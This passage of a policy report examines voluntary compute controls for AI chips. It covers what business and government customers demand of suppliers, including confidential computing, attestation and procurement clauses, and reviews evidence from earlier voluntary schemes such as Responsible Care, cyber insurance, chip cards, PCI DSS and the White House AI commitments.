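Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued risky bonds could choose the credit rating agency that would rate those bonds most generously. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The ownership ban removes one conflict of interest, but a verifier that fails too many customers would still lose business to a more lenient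 one unless the state was willing to revoke the lenient one's license.

Connecticut will test the idea under a law signed in June 2026, which lets the state license up to five verifiers in a pilot that begins in July 2027. The state decides which harms to prevent, and the verifiers write the technical criteria, so a verifier could require evidence from chips. Participation is voluntary, but companies that pass can use the result as evidence if someone sues them, a benefit that no insurance exclusion offers.

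## Surveys and contracts: what business customers ask suppliers to prove

An insurer can usually offer a supplier only a slightly lower premium, but a customer can take its business elsewhere. Large customers routinely use that threat to get security measures that no law requires. They mostly ask for measures that protect their own data, so their demands support some compute controls but not others.

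### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a hospital group wants AI software that writes up doctors' notes. A startup offers it for $600,000 a year and runs it on chips that it rents from a cloud company for $150,000. (All the figures in this example are made up.)

The hospital starts with a security questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions, from password rules to who may enter the server room. The startup knows the answers about its own staff, but for the server room it copies what the cloud company has published. Nobody has checked any of these answers yet, but if the hospital writes them into the contract, a false one could get the startup sued.

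The hospital asks for certificates so that it doesn't have to check everything itself. American buyers often want a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's security measures. A Type I report covers how well the supplier designed those measures, as of one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is the equivalent for managing AI.

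None of the three requires signed evidence from a chip. A supplier can list confidential computing among its security measures, and a SOC 2 auditor would then test it, but the supplier decides whether to list it. AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents that comes with insurance, doesn't require signed chip evidence either. The supplier's auditor will also usually leave the cloud company out of the audit and refer readers to the cloud company's own report.

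Next, the hospital asks for a right to audit. The startup can let the hospital's inspectors into its own offices but not into someone else's data center. Large cloud companies generally give ordinary customers audit reports instead of visits. European banks also get inspection rights, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them in the banks' contracts for critical technology services.

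The hospital's last resort is to buy from someone else. Suppose it insists on confidential computing, which adds 10 percent to the startup's cloud bill. The startup would be willing to spend $15,000 to keep a $600,000 customer. But if its cloud company doesn't offer the feature, the startup can only threaten to take away $150,000 of business. If the feature would cost the cloud company $3 million a year, and the company makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, about 67 customers of that size would have to be ready to leave for the feature to be profitable. The pressure weakens at each step down the chain because each supplier receives only part of the money. Standard questionnaires partly make up for this by leading thousands of buyers to ask for the same thing.

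### How many companies use confidential computing

*Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports a survey that the research firm IDC ran in July 2025. IDC gave 600 managers a definition of confidential computing and asked which option best represented their organization's "adoption stage."

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Currently deployed in production workloads | 18.3 percent |
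| Piloting or testing use | 56.7 percent |
| Planning to deploy in next 24 months | 18.7 percent |
| No active deployment plans | 6.3 percent |

Only the first row describes real use, but the executive summary adds the first two rows to get its figure of 75 percent of organizations "already using" the technology. A pilot can be one engineer's experiment, and a plan requires no commitment.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include companies that sell the technology, sponsored the survey, and its sample was weighted toward likely users. Every respondent worked weekly on systems for confidential or regulated data. Half came from finance, healthcare and government, where an average of 29 percent reported production use, compared with 8 percent in other sectors. If those three sectors made up a fifth of the sample instead of half, the overall share reporting production use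 would fall from 18 percent to about 12 percent.

Some respondents also seem to have overstated their organization's adoption of confidential computing. About 12 percent said they were not very familiar with it or not familiar at all, yet only 6 percent had no plans for it. So around half of those unfamiliar with it must have said that their organization was using it, testing it or planning to. It is also odd that 78 percent of all respondents called it a niche technology with limited proof points when three-quarters said they were using it.

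In the survey, 84.5 percent named the work of validating attestation as a key challenge in using confidential computing, while only 21 percent named slower performance. That is worrying for anyone who hopes to build oversight on this technology, because a customer that turns on protected mode without checking the signed attestation reports is still relying on the cloud company's word. The survey covers confidential computing on any kind of processor, so it doesn't show how many companies use it on AI chips.

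Part of the demand also comes from law. DORA, an EU law, requires financial companies to protect data in use, and 77 percent of those asked about it said it made them more likely to consider confidential computing, though most of those said only "a little more likely." Just 165 of the 600 respondents were in France or Germany, the only EU countries in the survey.

Other figures are weaker still. Rallies' *62% Cite Data Sovereignty Risks Slowing AI Cloud Projects* reports that 80 percent of the network operators and businesses in another survey planned to deploy confidential computing within 12 months. The survey apparently came from Arqit, which sells encryption products. Gartner, a research firm, predicts that by 2029 confidential computing will secure more than 75 percent of operations on untrusted infrastructure. *Confidential Computing*, a page that tracks the accuracy of Gartner's forecasts,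 says it is too early to judge this one and describes adoption as "still early."

### Private AI services from Apple, Google and Meta

Some technology companies have done far more to prove they keep data secret than any questionnaire would require. *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced Apple's system for handling AI requests too heavy for a phone, points out that researchers generally can't verify an ordinary cloud service's promise not to log users' data. A routine software update could also break that promise without anyone outside noticing.

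Apple responded in 2024 by publishing the software that its servers run. An iPhone sends a request only to a server that can prove, by attestation, that it is running a version listed in a public log. Researchers can run the published software on their own Macs, and Apple pays up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. Apple (2026) also publishes an Ernst & Young audit report on how Apple sets up the servers.

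Apple became a customer in 2026, when it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that part of the service would run on Google Cloud, with Nvidia's help, under the same privacy commitments. One commitment is that nobody has privileged access to a running server, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. TechYes reports that Apple can't inspect the supply chains of Google, Intel and Nvidia as it does its own, so it keeps a permanent, verifiable ledger of every piece of Google's hardware that the service uses.

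This is the best example so far of a business customer getting compute controls from a cloud company without a law. An auditor of AI chips would also want a ledger of approved machines, attestation and protection from the operator. But Apple is one of the richest companies in the world, and few customers could get Google to accept such terms. The arrangement also leaves open a common business question about where data is processed. *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, asks what proof developers can get of where Apple processed a request, and whether customers in regulated industries can keep their data in one region.

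Google's service, Private AI Compute, gives outsiders less to check. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the architecture and then selected components. NCC Group concluded in its *Public Report* (2025) that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing users' data, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so." The reviewers also found three problems with how Google had implemented attestation and a timing flaw that, under certain conditions, could reveal who had sent a request, though Google rated the timing flaw low risk, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google's technical brief lists deeper independent verification as future work. For now, outsiders have to rely on a review that Google paid for, though NCC Group published unflattering findings.

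Meta announced a similar service for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, in April 2025. Meta said it would record fingerprints of the approved software in a log run by another company, so that it couldn't secretly swap in a different version.

All three services are designed to prove that the operator can't read a user's request, not that the request was harmless.

### Which demands overlap with compute controls

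Several things that business customers already ask for would be easier to prove with a compute control.

| What the customer wants | Evidence it usually accepts | What a compute control would add |
|---|---|---|
| Its data stays in one country | A written list of regions | Location verification could show where the chip that did the work was |
| Servers run genuine, up-to-date firmware | An auditor's sample of maintenance records | Attestation can check each server before each job |
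| The cloud company's staff can't read its data | Access rules and logs | Confidential computing blocks access |
| It gets the AI model it paid for | The supplier's word | Attestation could show which model was running |

The first row is only a loose match between data location and chip location. In Cisco's 2025 survey of about 2,600 privacy and security professionals, 90 percent thought data was safer when stored locally, so the concern is widespread. But a customer wants to know where every copy of its data is, including backups on ordinary disks, and a chip's location doesn't reveal that. An export official needs to know where all the chips are, and a cloud company can keep a German bank's data in Frankfurt as promised while other chips it bought go missing.

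The last row could matter most for safety. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that an AI company could replace the promised model with a cheaper one and its customers would have no reliable way to tell. The public also has no proof that the model on sale is the one that passed the safety tests. A bank worried about being overcharged and a regulator worried about untested models could therefore use the same signed statement.

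Few standards exist for such evidence, which makes it hard for a purchasing department to require suppliers to meet one. Ruiloba Portilla reviewed 84 technical standards related to hardware verification and found that only 14 percent applied to graphics processors, the family that includes most AI chips. The review was a student project that used AI tools to find and sort the standards, so the percentage is approximate.

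Customers have little reason to ask for the other compute controls, such as reporting of training runs. A hospital may demand limits on what the supplier does with the hospital's data, such as a ban on training models with it, but it would not want to answer questions about its own work.

### Secrecy from the cloud company, and from everyone else

Confidential computing hides a criminal's malware as well as it hides a hospital's records, so as more customers buy it, a dangerous customer who uses it becomes harder to notice.

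This conflict existed before confidential computing reached AI chips. OpenAI and Microsoft have normally kept business customers' prompts for a limited time to investigate abuse, but both have let approved customers opt out for good reasons, such as medical confidentiality. The companies could vet these customers first, which limits the danger, but afterward they had fewer records to examine for abuse.

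Supporters of chip-based oversight reply that attestation can disclose chosen facts and hide the rest. Ruiloba Portilla breaks this into three tasks. First, both sides agree on the software that will do the checking. Second, the servers keep records that nobody can secretly alter. Third, the agreed software reads those records inside a protected area and gives the cloud company or a regulator only an answer, such as "every request went through the safety filter," without revealing the requests.

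Running all of this on every server would be expensive. A cheaper version redoes only a random sample of the recorded work on separate, trusted servers. This catches widespread cheating but can miss rare cases. If a customer falsified 100 records out of a million and the checker redid 1 percent of all the records, it would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one false record. With ten false records, the chance would be just under 10 percent, and a single dangerous job would almost certainly go undetected.

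Petrie and colleagues concede that the records also can't show a job's purpose. The method therefore works best for facts with a clear technical definition, such as how much computation a job used or whether an approved filter was present.

The reply is right that secrecy and oversight can coexist, but it doesn't explain who would pay for the oversight. None of the 84 standards that Ruiloba Portilla reviewed covered the last step, which is releasing a verified answer from private records. A customer who buys confidential computing gets the secrecy without that step, and a cloud company that insisted on the step would risk losing business. An insurer, a regulator or a very large customer would probably have to ask for it.

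### The government as a customer

The United States government is a very large customer, and its purchasing rules fall between market demand and law. No company has to sell to it, but those that do accept terms it can enforce far more harshly than a customer such as a hospital could.

For cloud services, the main hurdle is FedRAMP, the program that certifies them for use by federal agencies. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes its recently rewritten rules mandatory from January 1, 2027. Cloud companies must file quarterly reports and follow formal procedures for telling the government about significant changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP can also reward companies with faster certification. In August 2025, the government's central purchasing agency announced a fast track for conversational AI services that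 could meet the requirements of a newer, more automated process within two months (GSA, 2025).

Commercial and government checks are beginning to merge. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* describes a plan to accept existing assessments, including SOC 2 Type II reports, as part of a temporary route to the lowest level of certification. After a pilot with 14 qualifying submissions, FedRAMP (2026) concluded that companies could build automated checks into the tools they already use. Attestation would suit such a system because software can check a signed report in moments. Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025 that security standards such as FedRAMP should require attestation and protection against tampering. This requirement would reach many cloud companies without a new law, although the largest ones run separate data centers for government work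 and could add the controls only there.

A new AI contract clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA) took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers government purchases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that contractors must pass the clause's terms on to subcontractors that handle government data, and must tell GSA within 72 hours of any material violation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) adds that the government can test a model itself and suspend its use at any time.

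The clause doesn't cover chip designers that never handle government prompts, however. A June draft had assigned duties by a company's role in building or running the model. Nvidia's head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, argued that "obligations should follow the data," and the final version takes that approach, so it covers cloud companies that process government prompts. Cloud hosts may access government data only as far as the contract requires, and confidential computing could enforce that limit. But contractors can show compliance with records of their due diligence and "subcontractor attestations," which here are statements from suppliers, not from chips.

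Defense contracts may go further. Section 1513 of the defense act that became law in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. The Pentagon must then build the framework into its contract rules and its certification program for contractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). If the framework included attestation or tamper protection, the Justice Department could pursue a contractor that falsely claimed to have it. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady run of settlements the department reached in 2025 with companies that had accepted government security terms and not met them.

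Government customers don't always ask for more control. GSA's first draft, in March 2026, would have given the government a license to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose." According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, it would also have overridden suppliers' safety policies, so a model could not have refused a lawful government request on the grounds that its developer prohibited that use. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA removed both provisions in June after heavy criticism from industry. Like the hospital, the government had asked for strict limits on suppliers' use of its data but resisted limits on its own use of their products.

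## Measured results of earlier voluntary schemes

Nobody has measured whether a voluntary compute control reduces harm, because the controls are too new and the worst harms are rare. But chemical companies, insurers and card networks have run voluntary safety and security schemes for decades, and researchers have measured the results of several.

### Why members look safer

Firms that choose to join a voluntary scheme usually already differ from those that don't. Comparing members with non-members can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the scheme's effect, a problem called selection bias.

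Suppose 1,000 data center operators can apply for a security certificate that has no effect on their security. Half are careful and have 2 serious incidents a year per 100 operators, while the careless half have 10. Most of the careful operators get certified, and most of the careless ones don't.

| | Careful operators | Careless operators | Incidents a year | Incidents per 100 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
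| Members | 400 | 100 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Non-members | 100 | 400 | 42 | 8.4 |

Members have 57 percent fewer incidents per operator than non-members, but the total would be 60 a year with or without the certificate. The certificate would therefore not help a government reduce incidents, though an insurer could still use it to find safer customers and charge them less.

The bias can also make a useful scheme look like a failure. If mostly careless operators joined, perhaps to improve their image, members would have 8.4 incidents per 100 operators and non-members 3.6. Even if the scheme then prevented a quarter of members' incidents, members would still have 6.3, more than non-members.

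### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

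The program's six codes list more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. During the program's first decade, the association expelled no members for breaking the codes, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle persuasion with no force behind it.

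*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) is the best-known test of the program. It covers 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the program in 1990, and 160 in 1996, so non-members provided a large comparison group. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that factories must report to a federal inventory, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with what was normal for its size and line of business.

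Members started out dirtier than similar firms, and their emissions relative to their industry then improved more slowly. In a stricter test of whether firms changed after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left. The data therefore give no sign that the program reduced members' pollution, and weak evidence that members did worse than other firms.

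Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the same decade. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members kept to roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Without non-members as a comparison group, the association could have credited its program with the drop in emissions.

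In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticized King and Lenox's methods. King and Lenox had estimated the size of some facilities from a production figure that factories reported inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Their stricter test also depended on the few plants whose status changed.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger examined 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used a cleverer way to deal with selection bias. Companies join Responsible Care as a whole, so a plant can end up in the program for reasons unrelated to it. For example, if local politics in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, membership costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. The researchers used this kind of variation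 to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plant. They checked for this possibility statistically but could not rule it out.

In the raw data, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000 for members of the program, compared with 2.6 percent for other companies. But when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared similar plants and corrected for which companies chose to join, they found that members did no better on average, and in some estimates members polluted 7 to 9 percent more. In their final published estimate, from a larger sample, members' toxic pollution was 15.9 percent higher than that of comparable plants.

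The program seems to have done much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A second method, which matched each member's plant with similar plants outside the program, gave an estimate of 0.66. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain because the estimates differ by a factor of more than four.

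The results probably differ because of who bears the loss. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, so a company gains from learning how other members prevent explosions, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbors. If the same applies to compute controls, companies might use an industry program to share ways of protecting their chips and model weights, but do little through it to prevent misuse that harms outsiders.

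### Adding outside audits

The trade association made outside certification mandatory from 2005. This gave researchers a chance to test whether the program had been missing an auditor.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after certification began in 2005. Certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities over the same years. Neither result proves that certification had no effect. Some companies may have improved before 2005 because they knew the auditors were coming, which would hide part of any benefit.

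The result makes sense given what the codes ask for. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction plan even if the company has reduced little waste. Similarly, confirming that a cloud company has a procedure for checking customers doesn't show whether the procedure would catch a front company.

In a later, more hopeful summary, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King argues that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and also need impartial checks. He adds that, according to a government report, his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise, but the studies of certification don't support that.

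The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so, as with the industry's success in the 1990s, we can't tell whether the program caused the improvement.

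### When companies keep their promises

Some promises do change behavior, and government inspectors seem to be part of the reason. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. A federal policy let companies get lower penalties if they found, reported and fixed their own violations. The study looked at which of the facilities that committed to this self-policing then complied better with the law.

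Facilities were more likely to follow through on promises to regulate themselves when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had a poor record. The same was true if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they mainly wanted the threat to go away. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

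Inspectors don't choose facilities at random, so closely watched facilities may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. The threats in the study came from a regulator dealing with a particular facility, a more direct threat than a bill in Congress. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about controls that a company announces under political pressure. Nvidia was under such pressure in November 2026, when it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location software, which had been optional for every customer.

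Customers can play a role similar to that of inspectors. Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied companies in China that held International Organization for Standardization (ISO) certificates, in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*. How closely a company followed the standard depended partly on whether its customers cared about compliance, monitored it and seemed likely to punish a breach. A hospital that asks its cloud supplier for a certificate and never looks further gives the supplier little reason to do more than pass the audit.

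### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI, and both sides of the debate cite it. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims data to learn which security measures worked and offer discounts for them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

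Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers never managed to price cyber risk accurately. Companies left many attacks unreported, and attackers kept changing their methods, so last year's claims were a poor guide to next year's. Insurers mostly sent customers long questionnaires instead of testing their systems. A company that encrypted its data badly could still truthfully answer that it used encryption. Most insurers based the premium on the customer's revenue and industry, so better security saved the customer little or nothing.

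In 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared for a surge of claims over ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until it pays. They raised prices sharply and became much stricter about whom they would cover. Trout, replying to Schwarcz and Wolff, notes that insurers have since agreed on some controls that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and endpoint detection, software that watches each computer for signs of attack. Insurers also now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the big cloud companies.

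An insurer that refuses cover penalizes the absence of a control, which is progress, but a required control isn't always switched on. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers said the authentication protected only the firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack, so the requirement had not protected the manufacturer.

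Insurers' claims data suggest that some of these controls work. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Clients that had hardened their systems, for example by turning off features they didn't need, were five to six times less likely to have an incident. Clients that used multi-factor authentication, the control insurers are best known for demanding, were only about 1.4 times less likely to have an incident, and only when they used it throughout the company.

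Those comparisons have the same problem as the made-up certificate. A company that carefully hardens its systems probably also trains its staff and installs updates promptly, so the figures probably exaggerate the benefit of any one control. The comparisons also include only insured companies, so they can't show whether insurance improves security. That would require comparing insured companies with similar uninsured ones, and there seems to be no convincing study of that kind.

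Trout also points to the fall in insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. For American cyber policies, it fell from roughly 70 percent in 2020 to roughly 45 percent in 2022. But insurers were raising prices at the same time. If an insurer with a 70 percent loss ratio raises prices by 56 percent and keeps the same customers and claims, its ratio falls to 45 percent although nobody is any safer. At the end of 2021, Marsh's American clients were paying more than twice as much as a year earlier, so price increases alone could explain the improvement.

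Trout says the healthy ratio is evidence that simple measures such as company size and industry are effective. Insurers can therefore make money without knowing which customers are careful. This supports Schwarcz and Wolff's argument at least as much as it supports Trout's.

CSIS is also skeptical. It estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification insurers needed to control risk instead of just pricing it. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, is more positive. It credits questionnaires and discounts with raising standards across whole industries, but gives no figures alongside that claim.

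The evidence suggests that insurers got many customers to adopt a few well-known and fairly cheap controls, but only about two decades after the market began, once large losses had frightened the insurers. It is unknown whether total losses fell as a result.

### Cyber Essentials

Britain has a simpler scheme with a more impressive reported figure. The government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to promote five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on who can use an account, and defenses against malicious software. To get the ordinary certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside assessor reviews the answers. The assessor also tests the company's systems for the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus.

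The British government reports that organizations with these controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. This is a simple comparison, and companies that apply for a security certificate are probably more careful to begin with. But if that alone explained the difference, the other companies would have to claim more than 12 times as often for reasons unrelated to the controls, which seems unlikely. The controls probably do some good, though the figure doesn't show how much. Many British companies also get a small insurance policy with the certificate, and any that forget they have it won't claim on it, which would also lower the claim rate.

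In government surveys, only about 3 percent of British businesses say they hold the certificate, even though the government has required it for some of its own contracts since 2014. When so few companies join, a voluntary scheme can work well for its members but have little effect on the wider economy.

### Chip cards and the liability shift

The strongest effect on adoption came from changing who pays for fraud. A chip card produces a new code for every purchase, so a thief who copies its details can't make a working counterfeit chip. France adopted chip cards in the early 1990s and Britain in the 2000s, but American shops kept swiping magnetic stripes, which are easy to copy. A shop had to pay for a new terminal, while the bank that issued the real card usually bore the loss when someone paid with a counterfeit.

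On October 1, 2015, the card networks changed that rule in the United States so that the loss went to whichever party lacked chip equipment. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could only swipe it, the shop paid. The bank still paid if both had the equipment. No law required any of this, and a shop willing to accept the risk could keep its old terminal.

Visa counted about 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.7 million by March 2019. Over that period, counterfeit fraud fell by 87 percent at the merchants that had upgraded. That figure covers only merchants that chose to upgrade, so it leaves out any fraud that moved to those that hadn't.

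Other events also encouraged stores to adopt chip cards, including the theft of about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013, which made card security front-page news. Gas stations give a rough idea of what would have happened without a penalty, because the card networks repeatedly postponed the liability shift for fuel pumps, eventually to April 2021. Many station owners waited until the deadline was close to replace their pumps, although they had read the same news as everyone else.

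Thieves also shifted to remote purchases, mostly online, where a card's chip offers no protection. According to the Federal Reserve, fraud with cards used in person fell 21 percent, from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud increased slightly. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the shift didn't cause all of the rise in remote fraud. A compute control that covers only some AI chips would similarly let smugglers and other criminals switch to the chips it doesn't cover.

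### The card industry's security standard

The card networks had less success with a control that companies have to maintain every day. Their Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) dates from 2004 and applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card details. It includes rules on encryption, system access and regular testing. The largest merchants need a yearly audit, while smaller ones usually fill out a questionnaire. If a merchant doesn't comply, the network can fine the merchant's bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant.

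Verizon, whose security business audits companies against the standard, has published how many organizations were still fully compliant at an interim check.

| Year | Share still fully compliant |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4 percent |
| 2017 | 52.5 percent |
| 2018 | 36.7 percent |
| 2019 | 27.9 percent |
| 2020 | 43.4 percent |

These organizations had met the standard before, but in 2019 nearly three-quarters of them had let at least one requirement lapse. Full compliance is a strict measure, because missing one item out of hundreds counts as failure. The organizations in the sample had all paid for an assessment, so they may well be better prepared than the average business, in which case compliance overall would be lower. Verizon also sells compliance services, so it benefits when customers worry about these numbers.

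It is harder to tell whether the standard prevents thefts. Verizon investigated card breaches over several years and reported that none of the breached companies was fully compliant at the time. But an investigator who knows that hackers got in will look hard for the gap they used, and most companies without a breach weren't fully compliant either.

The incentive for a chip terminal applies to every sale, and a shop that has installed one has little reason to remove it. PCI DSS, by contrast, depends on staff who keep doing dull work between audits. Location verification for AI chips could work like the terminal if it ran by default and the chip's owner couldn't switch it off. Customer checks are much more like PCI DSS, because they depend on employees doing each check well.

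### Why card networks can penalize

A card network has unusual power over the companies that use it. Every payment passes through its system, and its contracts bind the banks, whose own contracts bind the shops. A shop can't easily leave, because its customers carry Visa and Mastercard. The network can also see from the transaction record whether the terminal read a chip, so it doesn't need to send an inspector. Counterfeit fraud already caused losses, so the networks didn't have to create a penalty and only had to decide who should bear those losses.

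Most standards bodies and trade associations have none of these advantages. King and Lenox note that antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other, and that the chemical association's board consisted of executives from the companies it would have had to punish. An expelled member could also still sell chemicals. The card networks themselves faced an antitrust suit in 2016, when merchants alleged that Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover had illegally conspired to shift liability on the same day.

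In the AI supply chain, Nvidia comes closest to a card network. It has contracts with its buyers, its software could record whether a control is on, and few buyers can do without its chips. But unlike a card network, it has no loss that it could move from one party to another. Banks knew to the dollar what counterfeit cards cost them each month. When someone misuses rented chips to attack a stranger, the loss doesn't appear in the accounts of Nvidia, the cloud company or the customer unless a court orders one of them to pay. A contract could make a cloud company pay for model weights stolen from a server without confidential computing, because the customer suffers that loss. But the parties have no reason to add a similar clause for harm to people outside the contract.

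### AI companies' pledges to the White House

AI companies have also made voluntary promises, with no penalty for breaking them. In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and pay outsiders who report flaws. None of the eight commitments was a compute control, though confidential computing could help protect model weights.

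Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the group settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Nvidia scored 50 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

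The results varied widely by topic:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92 percent | Companies that make neither usually got full marks. The eight that do averaged 84 percent |
| Sharing information about risks | About 53 percent | All 16 had joined a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government access to their models |
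| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34 percent | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17 percent | Eleven companies scored zero, including Nvidia and Meta |

Every company published what its models can do, which also helps market them. None met the requirement to support efforts to help citizens understand AI, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

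A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some companies, such as Nvidia, also signed promises that fit model developers much better than chip designers. But the companies had made these promises in public, and outsiders still had no way to check whether most of them were keeping their promise about security.

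The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because Wang and colleagues didn't score companies that hadn't signed or examine what the signers did before 2023. Comparisons among the signers are subject to selection bias too. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but its four founding companies already had large safety teams when they started it.

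Later scorings by other groups used different questions, so they can't show a precise trend, but they don't suggest that companies became more open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic project, gave developers an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, after revising its questions. It found them especially secretive about their training data and training compute. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, graded eight developers on their safety practices, and the highest grade was a C+.

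### The schemes compared

Controls spread fastest where somebody lost money for not having them and a machine recorded whether they were in place. Outside checks alone did little to improve Responsible Care, and yearly audits with fines didn't keep most card merchants compliant for long. These are only a few cases from very different industries, and chips in card terminals also cost little compared with the fraud they prevented.

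| Scheme | Penalty | Outside checking | Legal threat | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None in practice | None | Fear of new rules after Bhopal | No cut in pollution compared with similar plants. Probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Possible loss of membership | Mandatory certification | Existing pollution law | No discernible further effect on emissions or accidents |
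| Self-policing under the Clean Air Act | Government fines | Government inspectors | Strong, under existing law | Facilities kept promises more often where inspectors watched closely |
| Cyber insurance | Refusal of cover or of a claim | Questionnaires and, more recently, scans | Lawsuits after data breaches | Insurers came to require some controls. Effect on total losses unknown |
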